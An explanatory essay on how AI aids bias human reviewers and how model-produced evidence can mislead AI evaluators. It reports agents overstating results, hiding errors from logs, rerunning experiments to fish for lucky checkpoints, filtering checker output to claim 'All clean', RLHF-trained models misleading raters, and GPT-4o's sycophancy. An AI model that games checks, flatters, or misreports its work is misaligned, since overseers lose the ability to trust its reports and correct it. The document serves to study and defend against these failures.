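The most detailed evidence on which kind of help works comes from Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*. They took 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's Gemini had given to real users, and specially trained raters established whether each sentence was accurate. The researchers trained a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro as a fact-checker that splits a sentence into separate claims, searches the web, selects word-for-word quotes as evidence, reasons about each claim and gives a verdict. They ran it 50 times on each sentence and used the most common verdict. They measured the fact-checker's confidence as the share of valid runs that agreed with that verdict.

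The fact-checker was right about 87.7% of the sentences, compared with 75.1% for ordinary raters working alone. But it was right about only 60.5% of the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or less, and people did better on these. A developer would sensibly send these sentences to people, so Jain and colleagues studied whether an AI that is less accurate than the raters could still help them.

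They divided raters into ten groups averaging 72 people. One group worked without help, and each of the others saw a different selection of the fact-checker's output. The table shows how often raters in five of the groups were right about the 280 sentences.

| What raters saw | All 280 sentences | Fact-checker's verdict right | Fact-checker's verdict wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
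| Search results | 68.7% | No clear change | No clear change |
| Search results and selected evidence | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Search results, evidence, reasoning and verdict | 69.8% | 86% | About 45% |
| Two opposing cases, one for each verdict | 64.9% | No clear change | No clear change |

The unaided figure is 69.3% in one of the paper's captions but 67.3% in the statistical appendix, and the lower figure also fits the split between right and wrong verdicts. The paper doesn't include the 45%, but it can be calculated from the other two figures in its row.

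Showing raters evidence without a verdict helped them when the fact-checker was right and did no harm when it was wrong. Adding the reasoning and verdict helped nearly twice as much when the fact-checker was right, but made raters much worse when it was wrong. Adding the confidence score gave a similar result, with 84% accuracy when the fact-checker was right and a significant loss when it was wrong. Telling raters that the AI was unsure therefore did not protect them, and neither did warning them in several places that the information could be misleading.

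Whether a display helps overall depends on how often the AI is right. If p is that share, then

change in raters' accuracy = p × gain when right − (1 − p) × loss when wrong.

With the verdict and reasoning on screen, the gain was about 15 points and the loss about 16. At p = 0.605, that works out to 9 points gained and 6.5 lost, a net improvement of only 2.5. If the gains and losses stayed the same, the fuller display would overtake evidence alone once the AI was right about 74% of the time. Jain and colleagues found that some other displays beat evidence alone on sentences where the fact-checker was more confident. But on those sentences the fact-checker was more accurate than the raters, so the developer had less reason to ask the raters.

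The harm from verdicts is better established than the benefit of evidence. When the fact-checker was wrong, the loss from showing its reasoning and verdict had a p-value below 0.001. The overall improvement from evidence had a p-value of 0.023, and it was the only one of nine comparisons with the unaided group to reach significance. If none of the nine displays had an effect and the comparisons were independent, there would be a 37% chance of at least one significant result. Evidence was also not significantly better than most of the other displays. The benefit is plausible, because quotes from web pages can be useful even if the AI drew the wrong conclusion from them, but the finding needs to be replicated.

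The researchers also offered some raters a bonus equal to their hourly pay if they got at least 80% right. The bonus did not reduce over-reliance on the fuller display, but it raised unaided raters' accuracy from about 61% to 67% on the sentences the fact-checker got wrong. With the bonus, evidence no longer gave a significant advantage (72.4% against 68.9%). The AI may therefore have helped ordinary raters partly by doing work that better-paid raters would have done themselves.

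### What changed with practice

Jain and colleagues later ran another wave with the same pool of raters, who by then had more fact-checking experience. Unaided accuracy on the 280 difficult sentences was 74.1%, slightly higher than raters had achieved with evidence in the earlier wave. Evidence no longer made a significant difference. The fullest display, with reasoning, verdict and confidence, lowered accuracy to 70.0%.

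The researchers conclude that help has to change as raters improve. The comparison between waves doesn't show that practice caused the improvement, because different people took part and weaker raters may have dropped out. But the evidence that the fullest display did harm comes from a comparison within the later wave, so it doesn't depend on why raters improved. If a company tests an aid on new raters and then keeps it for years, the aid could eventually make their work worse.

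This also affects the study's most favourable result. When the fact-checker decided the cases it was confident about and people decided the rest by majority vote, overall accuracy was 89.3% with unaided people and 91.3% with people who saw evidence. The raters with evidence worked later, and the researchers had opened the task to everyone who had taken part before. In the final wave, the same arrangement reached 90.3% with unaided people, so practice may explain about half of the two-point gain.

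### Suggested labels and the score of the model that suggests them

A suggested label gives raters the AI's answer without the evidence for it. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, tested such suggestions with 410 raters. In the main experiment, raters read 200 excerpts from conversations about health and vaccines in New York and chose from 20 labels, such as "Not wanting to get the virus". Some saw labels suggested by GPT-4. Five people judged each excerpt, and a label counted if at least three of them chose it.

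When raters saw the labels GPT-4 suggested, they chose 81–87% of them, compared with only 40% when they worked without seeing the suggestions. With suggestions, "Basing decisions on data" went from one of the rarest labels (4 uses) to one of the more common ones (19 uses). A public health department reading the results would have reached a different conclusion about why people get vaccinated.

The researchers then graded GPT-4 against the human labels. Its average F1 score, which combines how many of its labels were right with how many it missed, was 0.47 against the unaided labels and 0.79 against the labels from people who had seen its suggestions. GPT-4's labels were identical in both cases, so the whole increase came from differences in the human labels. A model from Meta's Llama family, tested the same way, gained slightly more, from 0.44 to 0.79.

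The usual checks would not have caught this. All five raters agreed with a suggested label 8% of the time without help and 38% of the time when the interface highlighted the suggestions in advance. High agreement normally suggests reliable labels, but here people agreed because they had seen the same suggestion. Raters also felt more confident but weren't faster, although answering an extra question about the suggestions may have slowed them down. Since there were no independently established correct labels, the experiment can't show that the aided labels were worse, and GPT-4 may have suggested some good labels that people had overlooked. But an evaluator can't use labels that a model suggested as an independent test of that model.

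### The effort of disagreeing

Accepting an AI's suggestion usually takes one click, while rejecting it may mean writing a correction. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this difference in effort matters. The researchers showed 2,784 people ten tables from company reports on greenhouse gas emissions. Above each table was a suggestion such as "The 2020 Scope 3 emissions are 533, according to the AI", and people had to say whether it was correct. The researchers wrote these suggestions themselves, so they knew which were wrong.

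They varied the task in three ways:

- Half the participants had to type the right value whenever they rejected a suggestion, and the others only had to mark it as incorrect.
- The first three suggestions were either all right or all wrong.
- Half the participants could earn a bonus for being among the most accurate 10%.

The researchers measured performance on the last seven tables, four of which had a wrong suggestion.

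People who had to type a value rejected fewer of the AI's suggestions. They missed more errors, but they also rejected fewer correct suggestions, so their accuracy did not fall. It was 68% with the extra step and 66% without, and the researchers found no difference after adjusting for participants' characteristics. The extra effort seems to have made people more reluctant to object without making them worse at telling correct suggestions from incorrect ones.

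That reluctance can still do harm in a safety review, where missing a dangerous failure is usually worse than raising a false alarm. Accuracy is a poor measure there. If 5 of 100 suggestions are wrong, a reviewer who accepts them all is 95% accurate but misses all 5 errors.

Neither the bonus nor the accuracy of the first three suggestions made a meaningful difference. The second result is surprising, since one might expect three errors in a row to make people more careful. It is also mildly reassuring for evaluators who worry that a good start will make reviewers less careful, although ten tables may be too few for that to happen.

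The type of error mattered far more. People caught 82% of errors that looked like typing mistakes and about 77% of those where the AI had taken a number from the wrong cell. They caught only 31% of errors that broke a rule for what counts as a valid figure, even though the rules were at the bottom of every screen. Human review may therefore remove the obvious errors and leave those that take some understanding to notice.

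Attitudes to AI predicted performance better than age, sex or ethnicity did. About 1,200 of the participants had answered a survey on AI and automation a week earlier. Those who viewed AI more favourably accepted more wrong suggestions and were less accurate, while sceptics caught more errors but also rejected more correct suggestions. The researchers couldn't assign attitudes at random, so something else about these people may explain the difference. More than half the suggestions in the measured tables were wrong, which gave sceptics an advantage that could shrink or reverse with a better AI.

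Beck and colleagues point out that AI researchers probably like AI more than most people do, and so may miss errors when they evaluate AI systems themselves. This is a reason for a developer to include some sceptics among its safety reviewers.

### Choosing what experts trust

An early experiment shows what can happen when the designer of an explanation wants people to trust a system. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, asked 47 law students which facts an algorithm should use when predicting whether a defendant is too risky to release on bail. The students most often objected to race and gender, and most wanted the algorithm to use previous jail time and failures to appear in court.

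The researchers then built a classifier that did the opposite, using race and gender and ignoring the two facts the students wanted. They wrote three sets of simple rules to explain it, each of which matched the classifier's predictions for at least 97% of defendants. Different students saw either the classifier or one of the explanations, and said whether they would trust the underlying model enough to deploy it.

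| What the students saw | Share who would deploy it |
|---|---|
| The classifier itself | 9.1% |
| An explanation with race, gender and the two wanted facts | 10% |
| An explanation with none of these | 70% |
| An explanation with only the two wanted facts | 88% |

An explanation can match a classifier's predictions while being wrong about its reasons. Suppose a classifier keeps people in jail because of their race, and everyone of that race lives in one district. The rule "keep people from that district in jail" would match every decision without mentioning race. Real correlations are weaker, but the bail data contained enough of them for the explanations to work. The researchers had told the students that the explanations showed only correlations, but this evidently did not help much.

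Only 41 students took part in this stage, about ten per group, so the percentages are imprecise, but the gap between 9% and 88% is too large to put down to chance. The researchers let the remaining six students explore different explanations themselves, for example by asking how the classifier treated defendants of different races, and only one of the six trusted it. Six people are too few to establish that free exploration protects reviewers, but the result fits the obvious explanation that they could now ask about what the designer had left out.

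### Setting up the help

The evaluator has to decide whether raters should form their own judgment before they see the AI's help. *First Impressions* (Wang, Goyal et al., 2026) found in a shopping experiment that AI summaries of product reviews influenced people more when they read the summaries before the reviews. The reviews had about the same influence in either order. People said the reviews were more helpful than the summaries, and often underestimated how much the summaries had affected them. A safety reviewer who reads an AI summary before the transcript may be similarly affected, so the transcript should usually come first.

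In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), people give an answer and a confidence rating, see the AI's advice, then give a final answer and a new confidence rating. If the software stores both answers, the evaluator can measure over-reliance directly, and can grade a model against the first answers, which its suggestions have not influenced. But raters do the whole job before getting any help. In workshops for *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), experts had 20 minutes to oversee an AI's grading of 82 student answers, or about 15 seconds each. They often tried to check every answer, and found this ineffective and frustrating. With that much material, it makes more sense to ask raters for unaided judgments on only a random sample.

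For difficult cases, giving raters evidence is a safer default than giving them a verdict. The evaluator should still check that raters do better with the evidence than without it, and repeat the check as the raters gain experience. Whoever selects the evidence also has some influence over the raters' judgments. The quotes in the DeepMind study were word for word, so the fact-checker could not invent them, but it could have left out a page that contradicted them. Giving raters the search results as well, as Jain and colleagues did, at least lets them look for such omissions.

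Accepting an AI's suggestion should take a rater about as much effort as rejecting it. Beck and colleagues suggest having one group judge the suggestions and another correct the ones the first group rejects. Alternatively, every rater could enter the value or mark the relevant passage, whether or not they agree with the AI. If missing an error is much worse than raising a false alarm, the evaluator might even make rejecting easier than accepting, and ask for a written reason only when a rater accepts.

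Finally, the party being judged should not supply the aid if there is a reasonable alternative. That party could choose what to leave out, as Lakkaraju and Bastani did deliberately, but even an honest developer's tool can be a problem. Google's fact-checker was a Gemini model checking sentences written by Gemini, and related models may share mistaken beliefs. Jain and colleagues could measure its errors because they had labels from trained people who worked separately. An auditor who has to use a developer's tool needs some cases with answers the developer did not provide, and should look closely at how reviewers do on the cases the tool gets wrong. This matters even more if the tool is the model being evaluated, since training may have taught it to produce work that only looks right.

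## Checking evidence produced by the model under evaluation

A model can affect how people judge it without planning to. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind used people's comparisons of short video clips to train a simulated robot hand to grasp an object. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports that the hand ended up between the camera and the object, where it only appeared to be grasping the object.

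The system didn't need to know anything about cameras or raters to learn to fake a grasp. Real and fake grasps looked alike from the camera's angle, so people approved of both, and training reinforced both. Adding thick white lines to the picture fixed the problem by making depth easier to judge.

Language models produce much of the evidence used to evaluate them. An AI agent, which is a model that carries out a task in many steps using tools such as a command line, usually writes the summary of its own work, and its commands affect what appears in the log. If people reward summaries and logs that look good, training can make them look better without improving the work.

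### Raters who see only part of the work

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out a theory of this problem. The rater sees only some observations, such as a log, and judges the work by what probably produced them. Let G be the true value of what the model did, and G_obs the value the rater expects after seeing the observations. The rater can then make two kinds of error:

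overestimation error = max(0, G_obs − G)

underestimation error = max(0, G − G_obs).

A policy is a rule for what the model does in each situation. Lang and colleagues define two ways in which a policy can be worse than a reference policy:

- **Deceptive inflation** means that the average overestimation error is higher and the rater's average estimate is higher too. The model need not intend to deceive anyone.
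- **Overjustification** means that the average underestimation error is lower but the true average value is lower too. The model gives up something useful to make a good impression, like a student who spends a supervisor's whole weekly hour going over last week's work.

Their theorem compares the policy that is truly best with the policy that looks best to the rater. It assumes that the same events always produce the same observations, that raters choose by the Bradley-Terry formula using their estimates, and that the developer has unlimited comparisons. If neither policy is best in both senses, the one that looks best must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both.

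This follows from arithmetic. The rater's average estimate minus the true average value equals the average overestimation error minus the average underestimation error. Moving from the truly best policy to the one that looks best to the rater raises the estimate and lowers the true value, so the difference between them grows. Overestimation must therefore rise or underestimation must fall.

Lang and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that installs software and can discard the error messages. Suppose the installation succeeds half the time. Success is worth 6 points, a failure with a visible error −4, a failure with a hidden error −5 because it is harder to repair, and not trying 0. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent discards errors. If the log is empty, the rater thinks there is a 20% chance that the agent hid a failure and an 80% chance that it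 never tried, so the outcome seems worth −1 on average.

| What the agent does | True average value | Rater's average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Tries, and leaves errors in the log | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Tries, and hides errors | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Does not try | 0 | −1.0 |

A model earns the most approval by hiding its failures, although reporting them is better. If raters compared a failed installation that shows its error with one that hides it, about 95% would prefer the one that hides it. Reporting errors would earn more approval only if raters were more than 80% sure that an empty log meant a hidden failure.

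Making raters more suspicious can cause the opposite problem, called overjustification. Suppose the installation has only a 10% chance of success, so that trying is worth −3 on average and the agent should not attempt it. Doing nothing leaves an empty log, and a rater who is 90% sure that an empty log hides a failure will value it at −4.5. Training will then favour an attempt that will probably fail, because doing nothing is rated even lower.

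Lang and colleagues also tried to correct for what raters could not see. In simulations with an artificial rater, a method that took the rater's beliefs into account found the best action in three of four cases where ordinary training did not. But a developer would have to know those beliefs, and some information never reaches the rater. A successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors, so feedback on the logs cannot teach the agent whether suppressing them is better. The theory also does not cover models that tell people directly what they have done, as most agents now do.

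### Whether training teaches models to mislead

The theorem shows the direction of the incentive, but not how strongly real models respond to it. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tried to measure that response with human raters. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Raters could consult the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other task, a model wrote a program. Raters could run it on their own tests and had ten minutes to decide whether it worked.

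The researchers trained the question-answering model with two reward models, one trained on people's judgments of similar arguments and the other on Chatbot Arena votes. For programming, they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests, because a pilot study had found that people mostly wrote a few simple tests. Thirty-five people then judged answers and ten students judged programs, without knowing whether each output came from before or after training. The false approval rate is the share of wrong outputs that raters accepted as correct.

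| Task and training signal | Change in overall approval | False approvals before training | False approvals after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

After training, false approvals rose by 24.1 points on question answering with the task-specific reward model and by 18.3 points on programming, while the models got hardly any better at the tasks. Less effort by raters doesn't explain the rise, because they used the full three minutes on questions both before and after training and took slightly longer over the programs written after it. The trained models invented more convincing evidence, and their faulty programs were harder to read but often passed every test the raters wrote.

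These numbers are much weaker evidence about ordinary training than they first appeared. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll report what they consider major bugs in the code. During training, the software cut the passages so short that about 88% of the questions could no longer be answered from them. The reward model never saw the passages, so it couldn't check the answers against them. Under these conditions, the model had little to learn except how to sound convincing.

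They corrected the experiment that used the general reward model by giving the full passage to both the model and its judge, switching to a newer language model and having it reason before answering. Accuracy rose to more than 70%, compared with 50% for guessing, and they found no sign that the model was gaining reward at the expense of correctness. When they cut the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance. Wen and colleagues replied that they had withheld information deliberately to imitate rushed raters, and that they had never rewarded deception directly.

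Wen and colleagues compared the raters' verdicts with known answers, so the human mistakes in the original study were real. People did accept more wrong answers from those trained models. The programming result also still stands, but it is less certain because the software had cut about a third of the task descriptions, and a limit on program length may have encouraged dense, unreadable code. Chandna and colleagues did not retrain the programming model or repeat any of the tests with people. They accept that training on approval creates an incentive to mislead.

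The study no longer gives good reason to think that standard RLHF usually makes models more misleading. The corrected experiment suggests that a model can learn to answer correctly when the relevant evidence is available, which is more useful for a designer to know. It can't show how much of the improvement came from letting the judge see the passage, because the model got the passage at the same time.

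### What current agents report about their work

Newer models still overstate their results when they write them up. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI in which agents had to invent a way of training AI models. The test compared their methods with a recent human method that they had not seen. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain after adjustment for its slower training, and Anthropic's Fable 5 produced no useful improvement.

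Both agents made their results look better by repeating nearly identical training runs and benefiting from the lucky ones. If a worthless method is run ten times, the best run will on average score about 1.5 standard deviations above the typical run. During the work, Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its write-up mentioned them only in passing. Sol's write-up didn't mention its reruns. Owen and Bye note that the write-ups weren't directly untrue, so a reviewer looking only for false statements could have missed the problem.

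Coding agents' reports on everyday work often contain unsupported statements too. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) compared 435 reports with the records of the sessions that produced them. The sessions came from SWE-chat, a public collection of software developers' sessions with AI agents. In 37% of the reports, the record contradicted or did not support at least one claim. The researchers could not settle every claim, and the developers had volunteered to share their sessions, so the 37% figure isn't an estimate for all coding agents.

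The researchers also studied 339 claims that agents had admitted were wrong or unsupported after developers challenged them. In 69% of these, the agent had overstated what it had achieved, often after doing real work. One agent passed 225 tests, uploaded its changes to the wrong place and reported "Done". Another filtered a code checker's output down to a line showing 236 files checked and no fixes applied, then reported "All clean". A later check found a formatting error. This resembles Lang and colleagues' installation example, because the agent's own command removed information that a reviewer needed.

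Reports also leave out most of what happened. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) analysed final reports from the same collection and found that the average report referred to only about one action in eleven. Some omission is unavoidable, since the median session had 59 actions and the median report made four claims. But some reports contained claims such as "All tests pass" when the agent had not run any tests.

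They also compared the order of actions in each report with the agent's plan and its log. The more an agent departed from its plan, the more its report tended to resemble the plan rather than what the agent did (a correlation of 0.55). The measure is coarse because most reports are short, and it doesn't show why this happens. But it suggests reviewers should be especially careful with a report that matches the original plan perfectly.

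Models don't always overstate their results. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), agents working on two research projects dropped their initial, more marketable claims and reported negative results instead. They also supplied a script to reproduce everything. A reviewer therefore can't assume that a model's report is either misleading or accurate.

### Checking the evidence

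The first precaution is to compare important claims with the record of the work. The software that runs an agent normally logs each command, so the agent doesn't write that part of the record itself. Its commands can still hide information, as the "All clean" case shows, so a reviewer needs the full output as well as the list of commands. Yang and colleagues suggest different questions for different claims, adapted here:

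| Claim in the report | What to ask | What to inspect |
|---|---|---|
| The task is finished | Which requirements and conditions did the agent test? | The original request, the tests and anything left undone |
| A check passed, or a number has some value | What does the full output show? | The unfiltered result |
| A change or result belongs to a particular product | Is it the right version, in the right place? | The file, its version and where the agent delivered it |
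| Something caused a problem | Did the agent rule out other causes? | Tests that separate the possible causes |

The third question also matters for numbers. *Beyond fabrication* (2026), a study of papers written by AI agents, distinguishes numbers that no experiment produced from numbers that came from a different experiment than the one named. A reviewer who searches the logs for the second kind of number will find it and may wrongly take that as confirmation.

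An AI can help with the comparison, but the evaluator has to test it first. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich had a person check 99 claims that an AI checker had already judged. The AI had accepted 37 of the 63 claims that the person found unsupported. Yang and colleagues got better results with a newer model. It caught 60% of unfaithful claims when they simply asked it to find them, and 87% when they built it into a tool that looked for specific kinds of error. That tool may make some of the same mistakes as the people whose labels they used to test it.

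Reviewers should also read excerpts that the evaluator draws at random, because the examples a model chooses may be its best ones. If 5% of transcripts contain a problem that reviewers would recognise, a random sample of 59 transcripts has a 95% chance of including at least one of them. Random excerpts are much less useful for finding rare events. In Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's data, about 0.3% of actions matched a pattern for commands that are hard to undo, such as deleting whole folders. A random sample of 59 actions would include one only about 17% of the time, so searching the complete log for them makes more sense.

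Re-running the work can reveal problems that a careful reading would miss. In *From Prose to Properties* (2026), re-running researchers' code showed that one paper reported a setting its released code did not use. For results that vary by chance, the evaluator should decide in advance how many new runs to make and count them all, which would remove the advantage that Sol and Fable 5 got from repeated attempts. But a successful re-run doesn't make the conclusion right. *Beyond the Text* (2026) points out that a paper can match its code perfectly and still rest on a badly designed experiment.

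The evaluator should decide what a report must contain before the model starts work. For each claim, the report could give the version tested, the test conditions, the supporting record and anything still unchecked. For research, it should also list every run, including failed ones, and every departure from the plan. In one of Yang and colleagues' cases, an agent assured a developer that a plug-in would start normally, but it had tested the plug-in only with a simulated program. The plug-in then failed to start in the real one. If the report had required an entry for what remained unchecked, the agent would have had to disclose that it had not tried the real program.

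A fixed format makes omissions easier to spot, but a model could fill it with vague qualifications. Yang and colleagues therefore propose scoring a report that hedges too much below one that accurately describes the same work. They have not tested whether better reports lead people to make better decisions. They also warn that a model trained against an imperfect checker may learn to evade it. So an evaluator should keep some checks out of training and examine different excerpts and results each time.

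## Deciding which results reviewers see

Reviewers can check every number in a developer's report and still make the wrong decision, because the developer chose which tests to run and which results to report. Economists have studied this problem among salesmen, company managers and prosecutors. Their work separates two kinds of control a developer may have. The developer can design a test whose result will favour release, or run several tests and report only the favourable results.

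### A test designed to win approval

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows that a prosecutor can raise the conviction rate by choosing how to design the investigation, even when the judge is perfectly rational, knows the design, and sees the full outcome. The same arithmetic applies to releasing AI models.

Suppose 30 of every 100 models are safe, and neither the developer nor the reviewers know which. The reviewers approve a model if it is at least 50% likely to be safe. Without a test they reject all 100, and with a perfect test they approve the 30 safe ones. A developer that only wants approval can do better with a worse test, one that every safe model passes and that a share q of the unsafe models also pass. By Bayes' rule,

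P(safe, given a pass) = 0.3/(0.3 + 0.7q).

The developer wants q as large as possible without this probability falling below 50%, which gives q = 3/7. All 30 safe models and 30 of the 70 unsafe ones then pass, so the reviewers approve 60 models, half of them unsafe.

The reviewers gain nothing from this test. They decide correctly on 70 models, approving 30 safe ones and rejecting 40 unsafe ones, but they would have done equally well by rejecting every model without testing. They still have no reason to ignore a pass, because it raises the chance that a model is safe from 30% to 50%.

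A developer can influence reviewers without lying, by choosing how a model is tested. Kamenica and Gentzkow describe designing an investigation as choosing the witnesses, the forensic tests and the questions for experts. A developer could similarly choose prompts that expose only some kinds of dangerous behaviour. The test might look strict because any model that fails it is certainly unsafe, but reviewers also need to know how many unsafe models pass. They could estimate this by running the test on models deliberately trained to misbehave.

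A stricter approval threshold also helps. If a share p of models is safe and reviewers approve a model only when the probability that it is safe is at least t, the developer can get at most p/t of its models approved, as long as p is below t. Requiring 90% instead of 50% cuts approvals from 60 models to 33, of which about 3 are unsafe.

In this example, 60% is the most a developer could achieve against rational reviewers. I would not expect it in practice, because real developers can't tune a test this precisely and most have their own reasons to avoid releasing a dangerous model.

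### Why silence is hard to interpret

The developer in that example has to report the result. According to a well-known argument, being allowed to keep bad results private wouldn't give it more influence. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagines a seller of boxes that hold up to 100 apples. The seller may say as little as he likes but may not lie. If he says "at least six apples", buyers conclude that there are exactly six, because with seven he would have said "at least seven". If he says nothing, they assume the box is empty. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same conclusion for salesmen and regulated firms, provided that the decision-maker can detect any withholding.

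Smith, in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, uses student grades to show how silence gives way to disclosure. In the example, grade averages are spread evenly between 2.0 and 4.0. If only students above 3.8 reveal their grades, the silent ones average 2.9, so every silent student above 2.9 would benefit from revealing theirs. Once they do, the remaining silent students average 2.45, and the process continues until only the worst student has nothing to gain.

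Safety reviewers could use this argument by treating any missing result as a failure, but only if they know the result exists. Hummel, Morgan and Stocken (2017), in *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty*, show that full disclosure no longer occurs when the audience is unsure whether the other party has anything to disclose. A developer with a bad result can then stay silent and look like one that never ran the test.

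Smith's lecture includes a formula for which results stay hidden. If scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100 and reviewers think there is a probability u that the developer has no result, the formula simplifies to

highest hidden score = 100 × √u/(1 + √u).

| Chance that no result exists | The developer hides scores below |
|---|---|
| 1% | 9 |
| 10% | 24 |
| 25% | 33 |
| 50% | 41 |

If 25% of developers have no result, they make up half of the silent developers and would average 50 if tested. The other half are hiding scores that average about 17. Reviewers who reason correctly treat every silent developer as a 33, which is right on average but far too generous to one that scored 5. Even if only 1% of developers have no result, others can still hide the worst 9% of scores, which are the ones a safety reviewer most needs to see.

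People are also less suspicious than the theory assumes. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports an experiment in which participants with private information disclosed what was favourable and withheld the rest. Many of the people they withheld it from were not sceptical enough about the silence unless they got repeated feedback. Safety reviewers may wait years for such feedback if the harm they are looking for is rare.

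Hummel and colleagues predict that a party that broadly shares the reviewers' aims will disclose extremely bad news but withhold moderately bad news. If they are right, a developer's record of reporting serious problems is weak evidence that it also reports smaller ones.

*Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (Dai, Fudenberg and Pei, 2026) combines the two kinds of control. Its main example is a drug company that registers one trial publicly and can run others later. Concealment is common in drug trials even though the law requires companies to report results. Dai and colleagues cite a study of 4,209 trials with results due in the United States, which found that only about 41% reported within the required year.

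In their theory, the possibility of hidden tests hurts the company's credibility only if the audience doesn't know how many tests the company could have run. If reviewers know that a developer could have run at most five more tests, the developer can prove that it has hidden nothing by showing them five more results. AI developers usually can't do this, because they can repeat many tests cheaply and outsiders can't count the runs.

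Counting the tests would not solve the first problem. In the release example, a pass is enough for approval and a failure is conclusive, so the developer has nothing to gain from extra tests. Dai and colleagues show that the developer can still get its 60% when reviewers suspect hidden tests. Reviewers therefore need a say in how the developer designs the test, as well as a full list of the tests it ran.

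### Choosing the best of many versions

Companies could test models privately on Chatbot Arena and withhold the scores, so they could select which results to publish even though the votes were real. Besides Meta's 27 private versions, Singh and colleagues found 10 from Google in early 2025 and none from academic labs.

If the versions are equally good, the highest score will be too high by an average of 0.56 standard errors with two versions, 1.54 with ten, 2.0 with 27 and 2.25 with 50. Most of this excess comes from the first few versions.

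Singh and colleagues tested this on the live site by submitting two identical copies of a Cohere model. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models in between. The margins of error were about 21 points either way, and Arena replied that they overlap and the difference is ordinary noise. That is correct, but a company that can publish only the higher score benefits from the noise. The margins imply a standard error of about 11 points, so the best of 27 identical copies would score about 22 points too high.

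The two sides also disagree about the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues report the result of their simulation inconsistently, as a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions in one passage and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. Arena pointed out that the gain depends on how much the simulated versions vary, which the researchers chose arbitrarily. It estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking to zero as new votes arrive. A rough calculation supports that figure. With 3,000 votes between evenly matched models, the standard error is about 6 points, so the best of 50 would be about 14 points too high.

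But different versions of a model are rarely equally good. Singh and colleagues submitted two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1059 and 1097, with nine other models ranked between them. If the true quality of 27 versions varies with a standard deviation of 20 points, and each score has a standard error of 11, the highest score will be about 46 points above the average score. About 35 of those points come from a real advantage and 11 from luck, and new votes will remove only the 11.

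Arena sees the real part as a benefit, because a good benchmark should help companies find their best model. I think that is reasonable for someone choosing a chatbot, but it makes the ranking a poor comparison of companies. A company with 27 attempts will usually beat an equally capable one with a single attempt, and it will have picked the version best at winning votes, as Meta's chatty Llama 4 entry showed. Arena says any company may submit as many versions as its capacity allows. It also says it published this policy in March 2024 and tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in early 2025. Singh and colleagues suspect that only some companies knew they could test several versions at once.

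Private tests also give a company data. When Singh and colleagues tested three versions instead of one, the share of the arena's prompts they collected rose from 5.9% to 19.4%. In a separate experiment, they raised the share of arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, and its win rate on a test called ArenaHard rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena replied that this test consists of 500 fixed questions marked by an AI. The experiment suggests that arena data helps with arena-like questions, but it doesn't show how far a model would rise in the human ranking.

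Singh and colleagues want the operator to publish every score permanently and to limit each company to, say, three private versions at a time. Arena instead promised that if a company had tested more than ten versions in parallel, it would mark scores as provisional until 2,000 new votes had arrived. Its "preliminary" label now has a similar purpose. New votes correct for luck in the earlier scores, but readers also need to know how many versions a company tried.

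Selection can do more damage in a safety test with a pass mark. If an unsafe model has a 5% chance of passing by luck, a developer who makes 27 independent attempts has a 75% chance of at least one pass. In tests of dangerous capabilities, however, reviewers should want the highest score from many attempts, since people who misuse the model can also try many prompts.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

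On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic: it told users what they wanted to hear. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

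OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes what the company knew when it decided to launch:

| Evidence | What it showed |
|---|---|
| Automated evaluations, including tests of behaviour | Generally good results |
| A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the update | Users seemed to like it |
| Hands-on testing by experts | Some said the model "felt" slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style |
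| Evaluation of sycophancy | None in the launch process |

OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance. But that work was not yet part of the launch process, and the expert testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy. The company had to decide whether to hold back an update with good results "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". It launched the update because users had responded positively, and later called this the wrong decision.

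The A/B test was weaker evidence than it looked. OpenAI had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI says can favour agreeable answers. The A/B test also measured these ratings, along with side-by-side preferences and usage. A model trained to win users' approval would likely do well on such a test, even if it won that approval through flattery. The expert testers judged whether the model behaved as OpenAI intended, so their doubts deserved more weight than a simple count of good and bad signals would give them.

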